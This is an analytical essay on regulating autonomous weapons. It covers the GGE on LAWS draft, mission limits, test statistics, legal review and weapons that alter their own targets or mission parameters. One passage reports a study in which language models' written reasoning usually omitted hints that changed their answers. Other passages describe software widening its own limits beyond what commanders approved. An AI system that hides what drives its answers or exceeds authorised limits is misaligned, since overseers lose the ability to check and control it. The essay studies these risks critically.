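Commanders can sometimes make up for a poor forecast of a weapon's effects by limiting what the weapon can do. The expected number of wrongful strikes in a mission is *e* × *n*, where *n* is the number of civilian objects the weapon encounters and *e* is its error rate, the share of those objects it wrongly strikes. A drone with a 1% error rate that encounters 400 civilian vehicles in a day will wrongly strike four on average.

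The error rate in the field is often unknown. If trials only narrow it to between 0.1% and 10%, the expected number of wrongful strikes in 400 engagements is between 0.4 and 40, which is too wide a range for most decisions. A commander who can't predict how the drone will perform can still limit its wrongful strikes by setting it to stop after two engagements. It can then make at most two, whatever its error rate.

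The cap doesn't make those two strikes any more accurate. If the error rate is 1% and the drone meets all 400 civilian vehicles before any military one, the cap reduces the average number of wrongful strikes from four to about 1.9. There is still about a 91% chance that both strikes hit civilians.

Limits on area and time reduce *n* instead. If a drone can reach only one civilian vehicle, and can strike it only once, it can make at most one wrongful strike of this kind, even without a cap. The maximum number of these strikes is the cap or the number of civilian objects within reach, whichever is smaller. If no civilian objects are within reach, the drone can't strike one, however bad its detector is.

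The law requires an attacker to direct each attack at a specific military objective as well as to limit the harm. If a drone strikes two vehicles chosen at random in a busy town and then shuts down, its commander has limited the damage, but the attack is still indiscriminate because neither strike was directed at anything military. Limits on a weapon can therefore replace prediction fairly well in controlling how much harm it might do, but they can replace it in directing strikes at lawful targets only if everything the weapon might strike is a lawful target.

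According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan told the September session that people can judge a system's anticipated effects only if they can anticipate its behaviour. This claim is slightly too strong for an area that contains only enemy armour, but even there the commander has to be confident that a drone will stay inside the area and stop when it should.

### What each limit leaves open

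Paragraph 7B of the GGE on LAWS draft lists limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. Paragraph 7D adds deactivation, and 7E adds a defined perimeter and a restriction to "military objects". All of these measures depend on the weapon keeping to its mission parameters, which 7C is meant to ensure.

A limit on target types controls what the weapon searches for, but it can't prevent mistakes in recognition. A drone restricted to tanks will still hit a combine harvester if its software classifies the harvester as a tank. The limit also doesn't protect people standing next to a real tank.

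Limiting a mission's duration reduces the number of civilians the weapon encounters and the age of the forecast it relies on. If the drone in the example above encounters fifty civilian vehicles an hour, cutting its mission from eight hours to one reduces the expected wrongful strikes from four per mission to one every two missions. A time limit can't prevent an error in the first minute, and a short mission can still rely on an old forecast. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the value of mission parameters depends on how far ahead people set them. For example, a ten-minute window that a planner chose three days earlier may open just as a funeral procession arrives.

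Limiting the search area is the most effective restriction when civilians are spread fairly evenly, because halving the radius of a circular zone removes three quarters of its area, and so about three quarters of the civilian objects. The limit can't keep civilians from entering the zone, and fragments and fire can spread beyond it. It also depends on accurate navigation, so a drone can leave the zone if the enemy jams its satellite signal.

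Of the four limits in 7B, only a cap on engagements works without any knowledge of the surroundings. The chair's suggested text for September left it out, arguably because the broader phrase "scale of the operation" already covered it. According to the United Nations transcript, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC were among those who asked for it to be restored. Norway accepted that the broader phrase covered the idea but wanted the guidance to be concrete. Its delegate described a cap as a limit on engagements "before some kind of reauthorization is required", which would let a person check the results of the first strikes before allowing more.

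A cap on the number of strikes each weapon can make does not limit how many people a strike kills. One wrongful strike on a crowded bus may kill more people than ten on parked cars. The cap also does little if an army launches enough weapons, since 200 drones limited to two engagements each can make 400 strikes. To limit the harm from the whole operation, a commander needs a cap that covers all the weapons together.

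Deactivation helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, has a working link to the weapon and is willing to use it. If a drone dives for four seconds and its operator needs ten to recognise the target as an ambulance, the drone will destroy the ambulance even if the switch works. At a consultation in May 2025, Human Rights Watch made this point about "kill switches", and the Interagency Institute warned that control means little once fighting moves faster than people can think. Mines Action Canada suggested that the group return to the problem of confirmation bias, people's tendency to notice evidence that supports what they already believe. An operator who expects to see a rocket launcher may not look hard for signs of an ambulance.

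The December wording also allows a mechanism such as self-destruction to substitute for people's ability to deactivate the weapon in time, because it joins the two with "and/or". A state could therefore fit a timer but no off switch. The timer would keep the weapon from remaining a hazard for months, but it wouldn't prevent a wrongful strike before the time ran out.

States disagree about whether these limits are compulsory. Israel called them "practical tools" for particular circumstances, and Canada said they were neither existing nor cumulative obligations. The ICRC, by contrast, said that every one of them is necessary for autonomous weapons, although the details will vary. It noted that the text sets no maximum area or time, and that armies already apply such limits to the autonomous weapons they have. Norway liked the chair's introductory wording because it described the measures as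 neither mandatory nor optional. This wording helped delegations agree but did not settle whether the limits are compulsory.

The ICRC's position is stronger when an army cannot predict its weapon's effects well. An army may not need a cap if it knows the weapon's error rate well and has real-time information about the area. Without either, it has little except limits to rely on, so treating them as optional would remove the main reason to think it had met the test in paragraph 2.

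### An old ban in practice, or a wider one

The ICRC argues that this prohibition, paragraph 32 in the July 2026 draft, only puts existing bans into practice. If so, it requires no more foresight than the law already does, but it is useful because it directs commanders' attention to whether they can predict and control a weapon's effects, which is difficult to judge for autonomous weapons.

The delegation that wanted to ban unpredictable systems as such would have prohibited some systems that pass the December test. For example, a swarm of drones might be used in a naval battle 300 kilometres from the nearest civilian ship. Nobody can forecast which warships the drones will attack or in what order, but all the possible targets are lawful, and the drones would run out of fuel long before they could reach anyone else. The swarm passes the December test because the law requires no further limits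 there, but a ban on unpredictable systems would prohibit it.

A reviewer could apply the wider ban before the weapon left the factory. The ban would also protect civilians from a commander who wrongly believed that the sea was empty. But it would prohibit some uses that threaten no civilians, and its supporters would have to set a threshold for unpredictability that does not depend on the circumstances of an attack, which the December draft avoids doing.

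The United States objected even to the narrower version. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate called paragraph 32 "unclear and duplicative" of paragraph 35, which required users to follow the rules on attacks. The delegate also opposed creating a new prohibition for conduct that existing ones already cover. The delegation was willing to work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting. Its objections that the rule was duplicative and that it was new can be compatible, because if states restate an old rule in different words, a court may conclude that they meant to change it.

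### Who decides what is reasonable

Canada suggested adding "reasonably" to the test in the paragraphs on control. The obvious objection is that states would judge their own forecasts. An army would decide how much testing was enough, keep the results secret, and then claim that any resulting deaths had not been reasonably foreseeable.

Sri Lanka made a similar complaint in September about the words "as feasible", which the chair had added to a paragraph on the factors that people should consider. Its delegate said that the phrase turned a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference" and might excuse unmonitored attacks in intense fighting, according to the United Nations transcript. "Feasible" is probably more dangerous than "reasonably", because a commander could be excused for not checking if checking was difficult. Under "reasonably", others could still ask whether a competent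 commander would have attacked without checking.

In the Galić case, the trial chamber asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. This standard doesn't depend on the army's assessment of itself. But few attacks reach a court, and judges would have difficulty applying the standard to a new weapon if the only people who understood the weapon worked for the army or the manufacturer. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Austria warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" at the preparatory meeting that followed the September session.

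Pakistan raised a further difficulty by distinguishing care, a standard for how people behave, from capacity, which is what they are able to do. A commander might read every manual, consult every adviser and still have no means of knowing what a new weapon will strike. If "reasonably" refers only to care, an attack with that weapon is lawful. To prevent this, states could specify that a commander who cannot find out what a weapon is likely to strike must not use it where civilians are within its reach.

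## What testing can show about predictability

Most of what an army knows about how a new weapon will behave comes from tests. Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines the usual concepts. Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do, and understandability is how well a given person can grasp why it does it. A system may be understandable to its engineers but not to the officer who launches it.

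Holland Michel also distinguishes technical predictability, which means that a system performs as well in use as it did in testing, from operational predictability, which means that people can anticipate its individual actions. A drone that maps minefields may find every mine, as it did in trials, even though nobody can predict which way it will turn at the next ditch. Reliability is a separate property that concerns only how rarely a system fails. A detector that misreads one vehicle in a hundred at random is fairly reliable, but a commander cannot tell which vehicle it will misread. A detector that fails whenever it snows is less reliable in winter but easier to manage, because the commander can ground it when snow falls.

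A later summary of the institute's work, UNIDIR (2023), describes autonomy as the freedom a system has in how it achieves its goals, and warns against confusing it with intelligence. A crude weapon with much freedom may therefore be harder to predict than a sophisticated one with very little.

### Why tested systems still surprise people

A detector based on machine learning may fail in surroundings unlike the examples it learned from, and its score on a standard test may not predict whether it will. To measure such failures, Barbu, Mayo, Alverio and colleagues built *ObjectNet* (2019), a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects at odd angles and against odd backgrounds. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues, 2021) compared two image classifiers that both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the standard test. On ObjectNet,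 the classifier trained on ImageNet's own images scored 32.6%, while the other, which had learned from a far wider range of pictures and captions, scored 72.3%.

More varied training data clearly helps, and later models do even better. But armies have few pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles, and even fewer that show them half-buried in rubble. Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021), also for UNIDIR, adds that sensors in war often supply incomplete, poor or false data, so even a vehicle included in the training data may look different from its training images.

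Enemies also try to deceive the weapon. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a US military test of a system for detecting people. Engineers spent days training it on Marines walking around, but it then failed to detect any of the eight Marines who tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

Attacks that fool one machine-vision system do not always fool another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie, Sato and colleagues, 2025) tested published methods of hiding or faking road signs on commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier laboratory results suggested. This is probably in part because many cars store a sign in memory once they detect it, so an attacker has to fool them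 continuously. An army therefore can't infer from laboratory attacks alone how easily an enemy will fool its drones.

Reading a model's reasoning might reveal a fault before it causes harm, but a typical image classifier gives no reasons. Some language models write out their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how far people can trust it. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so an investigator who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed why the answer changed.

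In early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the US military use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons, saying in a statement quoted by Varella that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for that purpose. This was a developer's judgment about general-purpose models, but many weapons use much narrower software.

Machines that interact can behave in ways that no test of a single machine would reveal. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, formed groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model. Randomly paired copies each chose a name from a list and earned a reward if their choices matched. Whole groups settled on a shared name without central instruction. In some cases they strongly favoured one name, although the copies had shown no preference when tested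 alone.

The naming game is very different from a drone swarm, but it shows why engineers have to test the group as well as its members. That work grows quickly as the group gets larger. Fifty drones form 1,225 pairs, not counting larger combinations or the enemy's machines.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a drone passes 300 civilian vehicles in trials and strikes none of them. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because a drone that makes rare mistakes may, by chance, make none in 300 encounters.

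If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually find the rate at which this chance is 5% and treat higher rates as implausible. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 trials without a failure, this 95% upper bound is about 1%. If the drone struck one civilian vehicle in a hundred, it would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty.

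| Result of the trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| No failures in 30 | About 10% |
| No failures in 300 | About 1% |
| One failure in 300 | About 1.6% |
| No failures in 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| No failures in 165,000 | About 1 in 55,000 |

The last row shows the error rate the vehicle detector in the earlier example would need in the busy town. At ten minutes a trial, 165,000 trials would take more than three years of round-the-clock testing. Armies can run trials in parallel or replay recorded footage, but few weapons programmes could stage that many realistic encounters outdoors.

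Testing can show that a weapon is unreliable in far fewer trials than it takes to show that it is reliable. If the eight Marines' attempts count as comparable trials, the system's failure in all eight implies, with 95% confidence, that it would miss at least 69% of such attempts.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers fly the drone past the same 30 lorries ten times each, and the software always classifies a given lorry the same way, they have 30 useful trials, not 300. The upper bound is then about 10%. Counting every frame of video as a trial likewise raises the total without adding much information.

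### Conditions the trials left out

Even perfectly independent trials support a claim only about conditions like those in which they took place. Suppose that 90% of the civilian vehicles a drone encounters in the field resemble those in its trials, and the other 10% are of a kind that was never tested, such as tractors covered in snow. After 300 trials without a strike, the upper bound on the strike rate for the familiar vehicles is 1%. The trials provide no evidence about the unfamiliar ones, so the drone could in principle strike all of them. The overall bound is therefore 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%.

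More trials of the same kind barely help. Even with 30,000 clean trials, the overall bound is still just over 10%, because the remaining uncertainty concerns the snow. A few dozen trials with snow-covered tractors would be far more useful, but the testers have to think of snow first, and an enemy looking for weaknesses will try things they did not think of. An enemy who discovers the weakness can also raise the 10% share by creating more of the conditions that cause it.

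A thorough test programme varies the conditions. If engineers want 300 trials for each combination of town or open country, day or night, snow or no snow, and camouflage or none, they need 4,800 trials. They would probably run most of them in simulation.

Delegates at the September 2026 session disagreed over important wording in the testing paragraph. The July draft had called for testing in "realistic and variable" environments, according to the ICRC. The United Nations transcript for 2 September shows that a delegate speaking for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security objected when the chair removed "variable", warning that the shorter wording would tolerate tests in a narrow range of conditions. The delegate suggested "representative and anticipated" instead. Australia wanted "realistic" back. The United Kingdom asked that simulations be included only "when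 necessary", since other methods may establish a weapon's performance.

"Representative" is probably the most useful of these words, because it expresses the assumption behind the 3/*n* bound. "Realistic" is weaker, because a test can reproduce one village in perfect detail and still provide little information about the next. The British point is fair for a simple weapon on a well-instrumented range, but a weapon meant for varied surroundings would need a great many outdoor trials to replace simulation.

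In *Box IV* (2026), its March 2026 statement on this part of the text, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots warned that simulations can only indicate how "simpler, deterministic" systems will behave. Complexity is a better reason for caution than nondeterminism. An image classifier whose software no longer changes is normally deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same picture, yet its answers to new pictures can still be unexpected. Engineers can also estimate the failure rate of a system that behaves randomly, if the simulation contains the things the system will meet. However, simulations tend to leave out whatever their builders failed to imagine.

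### Legal review of new weapons

Test results inform the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. When a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. This obligation applies to states that import a weapon as well as to the state that built it.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States, Türkiye, India, Israel and Pakistan are not, and article 36 does not bind armed groups. Some lawyers argue that every state has to review its weapons anyway, because it can't otherwise be sure of avoiding unlawful ones. Ukraine told the September session that review was an "emerging standard", according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate pointed out that some states outside the protocol review weapons effectively, while some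 parties have no review procedure. The United States, though not a party, has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974.

Article 36 does not require a state to publish the results of its weapons reviews or let outsiders check them. A reviewer who works for the ministry buying the weapon may also find it hard to reject a project after years of spending. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Britain considered this the most valuable part of the draft's paragraph because it could build confidence in how other countries conduct their reviews.

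Reviewers of autonomous weapons depend heavily on the engineers. If all the trials took place in daylight in open country, the evidence supports approval only for those conditions. A sensible reviewer would write them into the approval, so that a commander who wants to use the weapon in a town at night has to ask for more tests.

Türkiye objected to wording taken from article 36 because it has not joined the protocol. According to the United Nations transcript, on 3 September it asked the group, at a minimum, to delete the phrase about study, development, acquisition or adoption and to restore the words "as appropriate", which had softened the duty in the previous version. Switzerland reminded delegates that guiding principle (e), which the group adopted in 2019, contains the same phrase, though the principle begins with a reference to states' own obligations under international law. Türkiye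 eventually accepted the paragraph on the condition it set for every "must" in the text, that each state follows its own obligations, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September. On that reading, the 2026 elements impose no new duty to review on states outside the protocol.

### When the weapon changes after its review

Test results apply only to the version of the software that engineers tested. If they retrain a detector on new pictures, it may recognise tanks better and ambulances worse, so 300 earlier trials without a failure no longer prove much. A system that keeps learning in the field becomes a new version with each update. Repeating the 300 trials for every weekly update would take 15,600 trials a year, and there is no time to repeat them when a system updates during a mission.

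An army can avoid most of this by freezing the software before a mission and letting engineers retrain it only at base. The weapon then cannot adapt quickly to a new type of decoy, which is one of the main reasons to use a learning system. If the army lets the weapon learn during a mission, the reviewer has to assess how far learning could change its behaviour, which is much harder than testing one fixed version.

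Under the December 2025 draft, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" as too permissive. Britain preferred "material", which it said reviewers use more often, and the chair adopted it on 3 September because terms like "substantially" were too ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript for that morning.

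The main problem with learned software is that nobody knows whether a change is significant until they have tested it, and none of these words solves that problem. It would make more sense to require new tests after every change, and a new legal review if the results differ or the army wants to use the weapon somewhere new. Small updates would then need testing by engineers but not always review by a lawyer.

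The United States said it could not accept subparagraph 38(b) of the revised draft of 3 September, which covered modifications. Brazil recalled an earlier American suggestion that might have made it acceptable, which was to require a review only if a modification substantially changed the circumstances in which people could lawfully use the weapon. States would not have to review a cosmetic change such as new paint, but they would still have to run tests to know whether those circumstances had changed. The United States objected to the proposed rule more than to the practice, since the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons required engineers to retest systems after changing them.

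Britain also noticed a drafting fault. The subparagraph addressed whether a modification complied with humanitarian law, when it should have addressed whether people could still use the modified weapon lawfully.

### The four deleted requirements

Paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft contained the strongest demand for testable qualities, requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The December draft had left these terms out, and in March Stop Killer Robots asked states to restore them, arguing that people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects without them.

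At the September session, critics complained mainly that the words had no settled legal meaning. Israel said it was unclear what standards the words set or how they related to compliance with humanitarian law, and objected particularly to "traceable". The United States preferred to delete the subparagraph but was willing to keep working on the ideas if the text tied them to legal compliance. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the words as agreed terms with a shared interpretation.

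Britain conceded that the terms have no distinct legal meaning but pointed out that engineers use them widely. The University of Nottingham representative who defined predictability also defined the other three. Reliability would mean the probability that the weapon and its anticipated effects are as they should be, and traceability would mean recording, keeping and reconstructing the system's inputs and actions. These definitions answer the complaint that nobody knows what the words mean, but they don't specify what level a weapon must reach to pass a test. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported qualifiers such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", but these don't specify a level either.

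The complaint about meaning was most justified for "traceable". In Britain's account, the word generally refers to reconstructing a system's data and decisions, not to finding the person responsible. But in SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Bo, Bruun and Boulanin used "traceability" to mean the ability to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the people involved. An army with excellent data logs could meet the first definition but not the second if it had no record of who approved the mission.

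The chair's revised draft of 3 September dropped the term "explainable", which Chile, Pakistan, Peru and others regretted. Ireland wanted to keep the remaining ideas in some form so that later negotiators could take them up. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version left out all four terms.

Other provisions kept some of the substance of predictability and reliability. The Utrecht delegate argued on 2 September that a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate already requires predictability, and that the provisions on testing and bias cover much of reliability. Presenting the adopted report a week later, the chair said its measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript.

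The text requires only that understanding be possible because, as the chair explained on 3 September, actual understanding is difficult to ensure. In Holland Michel's terms, understandability depends on who is trying to understand. A weapon that its designers can explain might satisfy the requirement even if the commander who launches it does not know what causes its detector to make errors.

Traceability is the most serious loss from the text. The Utrecht delegate called it the concept least represented in the rest of the text, and proposed adding that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that let them review how a weapon functioned. The natural place for this was the paragraph on internal mechanisms for dealing with incidents, but by 3 September Britain was pointing out that the paragraph had lost its words about investigating and reporting. Logs matter for testing as well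 as accountability, because each recorded engagement tests the weapon under real conditions, including conditions nobody thought to simulate. Without logs, an army may not notice that a detector that passed its tests has started to fail.

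## Systems allowed to change their own task

Good test results are evidence of how a weapon performs the task it was tested on, but some weapons could change their own task after launch. Task-changing ability is a weapon's delegated power to alter its own targets, goals or mission parameters after activation without a new human decision. Because the power must be delegated, the definition excludes accidents, such as a drone drifting over a border after its compass fails. It also excludes a missile that an operator redirects by radio in mid-flight, because the operator makes the new decision.

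The December 2025 draft addresses a weapon's ability to change its own task separately from unpredictability. Paragraph 2 prohibits the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, while paragraph 7C concerns weapons that modify their own mission parameters.

### How much people hand over

The least freedom a system can have is to choose among targets in a fixed class. For example, a commander sends a drone to strike any air-defence radar in a valley, and the drone strikes one of the three it finds. In a statement before the September adoption, Robert in den Bosch placed such weapons within the characterisation of autonomous weapons. Nearly every autonomous weapon works this way, so a ban on task-changing that covered such choices would ban almost all of them.

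A weapon has more freedom if it can switch between tasks that people approved in advance. In December 2020 the US Air Force tested two small bombs that exchanged data in flight, under its Golden Horde programme. Planners had loaded a list of priorities and permitted manoeuvres. The bombs detected a jammer, ranked it below other targets on the list, and jointly selected which two targets to attack. A software fault then kept the new coordinates from reaching their navigation systems, so the bombs fell on a fallback point that the planners had also chosen. The Air Force's research laboratory stressed that the bombs could select only from predefined actions and could not break the rules of engagement loaded into them.

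A system goes further when it alters the limits themselves. A drone might follow a rocket launcher past the edge of its search area, stay up for two extra hours because it has the fuel, or add fuel lorries to its target list after finding no tanks. Two more hours over an empty sea may make no difference, but a drone that adds a class of targets will strike things that no person decided to attack.

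The greatest freedom a system can be given is to set new goals. A drone sent to destroy a convoy might instead attack a bridge ahead of it, or the power station that runs the railway, because either would also stop the supplies. It is hard to say where a new goal begins, since every plan has intermediate steps. Flying round a hill to reach a launcher is not a new goal. Destroying the radar that guards the launcher is also an intermediate step, but it is a separate attack that could kill the radar's crew and perhaps people living nearby. A sensible rule would be to require separate authorisation for any step that involves force.

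A system with more freedom to change its task isn't always more dangerous to civilians. A naval drone that sets its own goals but can fire only at warships in one area of ocean may threaten fewer civilians than a tank-hunting drone that can extend its search area by a kilometre into a suburb.

### Three ways to build it

A weapon can change its task by learning during use. If nobody is available to label new images, a detector that keeps learning has to treat its own answers as correct. For example, a lorry with a long pipe on its roof might score 0.81 for "tank", just above a firing threshold of 0.80. The drone strikes it, and the software stores the image as a tank and adjusts itself to score similar images higher. The next such lorry scores 0.88, and soon lorries carrying ladders pass the threshold too. The weapon now strikes a wider class of vehicles, although nobody has changed the settings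 and the commander's screen still shows "tank" as the target type.

Planning software can change a task without learning anything. It searches through possible sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest score, and searches again when something blocks the plan. How far it can depart from the original task depends on how engineers write the limits. If they make the search area a hard limit, the software discards every plan that leaves it. If they use a penalty instead, leaving the area only lowers a plan's score. For example, if destroying a launcher earns 100 points and each kilometre outside the area subtracts 10, a drone will chase a launcher six kilometres outside, because that plan still scores 40, but not one eleven kilometres outside, because that plan scores −10. A commander looking at the boundary on a map couldn't tell which kind of limit the engineers had used.

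Groups of weapons can also reassign targets among themselves. In one common method, each drone's software calculates how much time or fuel the drone would need to reach each target, and the drone that needs the least takes it. If the enemy shoots one down, the others repeat the calculation. Ten drones and ten targets allow 3,628,800 pairings, and nobody can forecast which one will result. That may not matter if all ten targets are lawful and a strike by any of the drones would do the same harm. But if each drone is confined to its own sector and limited to two engagements, no sector can receive more than two strikes, whereas if the drones can move between sectors, one sector could receive all twenty.

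For groups, what counts as "the system" also matters. Sari, in EJIL: Talk!, thinks the adopted words "operating together" could cover looser networks than the earlier phrase about functional integration, though in den Bosch maintained that the two mean much the same. The looser reading would strengthen a rule about self-modification. Under it, a server at headquarters that reassigns the drones is part of the system, so the reassignment counts as a change made by the system. Under the older phrase, a government might have called the server a separate command tool and its messages ordinary orders. But a large network includes many people, and a government might count a technician who approves one sensor's data as the human who intervened.

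### The rule on mission parameters

Under paragraph 7C of the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified" by the weapon itself unless a person intervenes. The reference to real-time machine learning is most naturally read as an example of how a weapon might modify them. The rule would cover a detector that comes to treat lorries as tanks, if target type is a mission parameter and the change is significant.

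This rule belongs to the second tier because it is worded with "should". It is one of several measures for ensuring human judgement and control, so a weapon that can rewrite its own mission is not prohibited for that reason alone. Paragraph 8 of the same draft was slightly stricter because it required that the measures "must be taken into account" in design, development and use, though a ministry could do that and still decide against a measure.

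Engineers could meet a requirement that a system "cannot" exceed its limits by adding a small separate program that blocks any strike outside them, whatever the learning or planning software proposes. An instruction in the manual to leave a feature switched off would not meet the requirement, nor would software that usually stays within its limits. Because the blocking program is simple, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the learning or planning software. This approach works well for limits on area, time and number of strikes, which a satellite receiver, a clock and a counter can measure, provided nobody is jamming the satellite signal. It works less well for target types, because the program would need its own detector to check whether a vehicle is a tank, and that detector could also be wrong.

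The December draft also weakened what people have to do before a parameter can change. The 2025 version that in den Bosch presented to UN member states required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The December draft requires only "human intervention", which an operator can provide by pressing a button without judging anything.

Acheson reports that some observers at the January 2026 consultation were uneasy about the word "significantly". They had a related concern that AI systems are continuously updated, and wanted the text to specify that changes to these systems must lead to new training and technical support.

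By September, delegations were also objecting to similar words elsewhere in the text. According to the transcript of the UN's *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico shared the concerns of Belgium and others about "substantial" in the separate rule on legal reviews. The next morning, in den Bosch presented a revised draft in which the mission-parameter rule was paragraph 37(d). According to the United Nations transcript, he described the changes to the rule as mainly stylistic and said the text now used "material" throughout. By the evening of 4 September, the rule had become paragraph 36(d).

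Delegations had spent little time on the issue. On the afternoon of 3 September, India said the measures under paragraph 37 were among the parts that had received less attention than others and needed more discussion, according to the United Nations transcript. In August, the ICRC had asked states to keep the full detail of the measures on human judgement and control.

"Material" is better than "significantly", though it is also imprecise. "Significantly" suggests the size of a change, which is a poor guide to whether the change matters. Lawyers often call a fact material if it could have affected somebody's decision. By that definition, a change is material if it could have altered the commander's judgement that the attack was lawful. Two hundred metres of extra search area would be material if it took in a clinic on the edge of a town, but not in a desert.

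Neither word covers small changes that add up. If a drone can enlarge the radius of its search area by 5% at a time, and each enlargement is too small to count, fifteen of them will double the radius and more than quadruple the area. States could prevent this by measuring every change against the limits that a person last approved.

They could also drop the word "significantly". A commander can decide in advance how much room a weapon needs for trivial adjustments, such as a wider turn in a crosswind, which is the usual argument for including the word. If the commander wants a five-kilometre zone with 200 metres to spare, the boundary can be set at 5.2 kilometres, with no changes allowed. Nobody then has to argue later about whether a change was significant.

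The December wording is also too broad, because "modified" covers narrowing the limits as well as widening them. Read literally, it would stop a drone from drastically shortening its own mission after detecting a crowd, although paragraph 7D of the same draft recommends mechanisms for self-deactivation. A rule against *widening* the limits would fit the purpose better. Engineers would still have to be careful about what counts as narrowing, since removing the requirement that a lorry carry a rocket tube shortens the target profile but enlarges the class of targets.

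The United States already applies something close to this rule to its own forces. Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, or else stop or obtain further input from the operator. Because the largest military power has such a requirement, it is harder for governments to argue that limits on self-modification are impractical.

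### China's "evolution" and France's altered mission

Two governments have used self-modification to help define the weapons they consider unacceptable. In a working paper for the expert group in July 2022, China listed five characteristics of such weapons. The first four are that they are lethal, operate without human intervention for the whole task, cannot be stopped once they have started, and kill regardless of conditions and targets. The fifth is "evolution", meaning that the device learns from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities to a degree "exceeding human expectations". China had given almost the same list in 2018.

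Read naturally, the Chinese list bans only weapons that meet all five criteria. It would therefore prohibit almost nothing, since an army could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch, and few armies would want a weapon that nobody could stop anyway. The evolution criterion is more useful on its own, but it covers only weapons that learn things their designers did not expect.

France's account concerns a weapon's authority rather than its ability to learn. In 2021 its defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, described a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework of use, particularly its rules for engaging targets, and can act without any assessment of the situation by military commanders. France has ruled out such weapons but would accept weapons that identify and engage targets within a framework that commanders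 have set.

The two criteria can give opposite answers. Planning software that switches its target from a convoy to a power station without learning anything hasn't evolved in the Chinese sense, but it is a clear case of what France rejects if no commander has assessed the new attack. A detector that unexpectedly learns in the field to recognise tanks from their tracks in the mud has evolved, but its mission is still the one its commander set as long as it targets only tanks in the same valley.

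The French criterion is the better basis for a rule about task-changing because it addresses the main problem, which is that a weapon is carrying out a mission no commander gave it. How the software arrived at that mission is mostly an engineering question. The December draft is closer to the French view, since it concerns the parameters and mentions machine learning only as one way of changing them. But both governments use their criteria to define which weapons should be prohibited, whereas the draft only lists self-modification among the things states should prevent.

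### Changing tasks and predictable effects

The table sorts weapons by whether they can change their task and how predictable they are, with one example of each combination. "Fixed" means that the weapon cannot alter its limits or switch tasks, although it may still choose among targets in its class.

| | People can predict the effects | People cannot predict the effects |
|---|---|---|
| **The task is fixed** | A missile hunts warships for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea | A landmine stays in a field for ten years |
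| **The weapon can change the task** | A drone hunts radars in an evacuated valley and, if it finds none, switches to rocket launchers there | A swarm over a town learns as it flies and adds new classes of target |

Landmines show that a fixed task doesn't guarantee predictable effects. A mine never learns and does exactly what its makers designed it to do, but whoever lays it can't know whether a soldier, a farmer or a cow will step on it years later. All of that uncertainty comes from the mine's surroundings. A drone with a fixed target profile and a detector that hasn't been tested in snow also has unpredictable effects, but some of the uncertainty comes from its software.

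The drone with two tasks shows that the ability to change tasks doesn't rule out prediction either. The commander may not know whether it will attack a radar or a launcher, but doesn't need to know after examining the valley and finding that either attack would be lawful there. Whichever task the drone switches to, its effects fall within a range that a person has already examined.

That reasoning depends on the list being short. A drone that can choose one of four target types, one of six areas and one of five durations has 120 possible missions. At five minutes each, a legal adviser would need ten hours to consider them all. An army could approve all 120 with one signature, but the signature would be poor evidence that anyone had considered each mission.

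The tasks on a list can also interact. For example, if two bridges lead to a town with a hospital, a planner might approve an attack on either one because ambulances could still use the other. A drone that destroys one bridge and then switches to the other has stayed within its list but cut off the town, an outcome the planner never considered because each attack was approved separately. Where this is a risk, the approval has to cover combinations of tasks, so even a short list needs more review than its length suggests.

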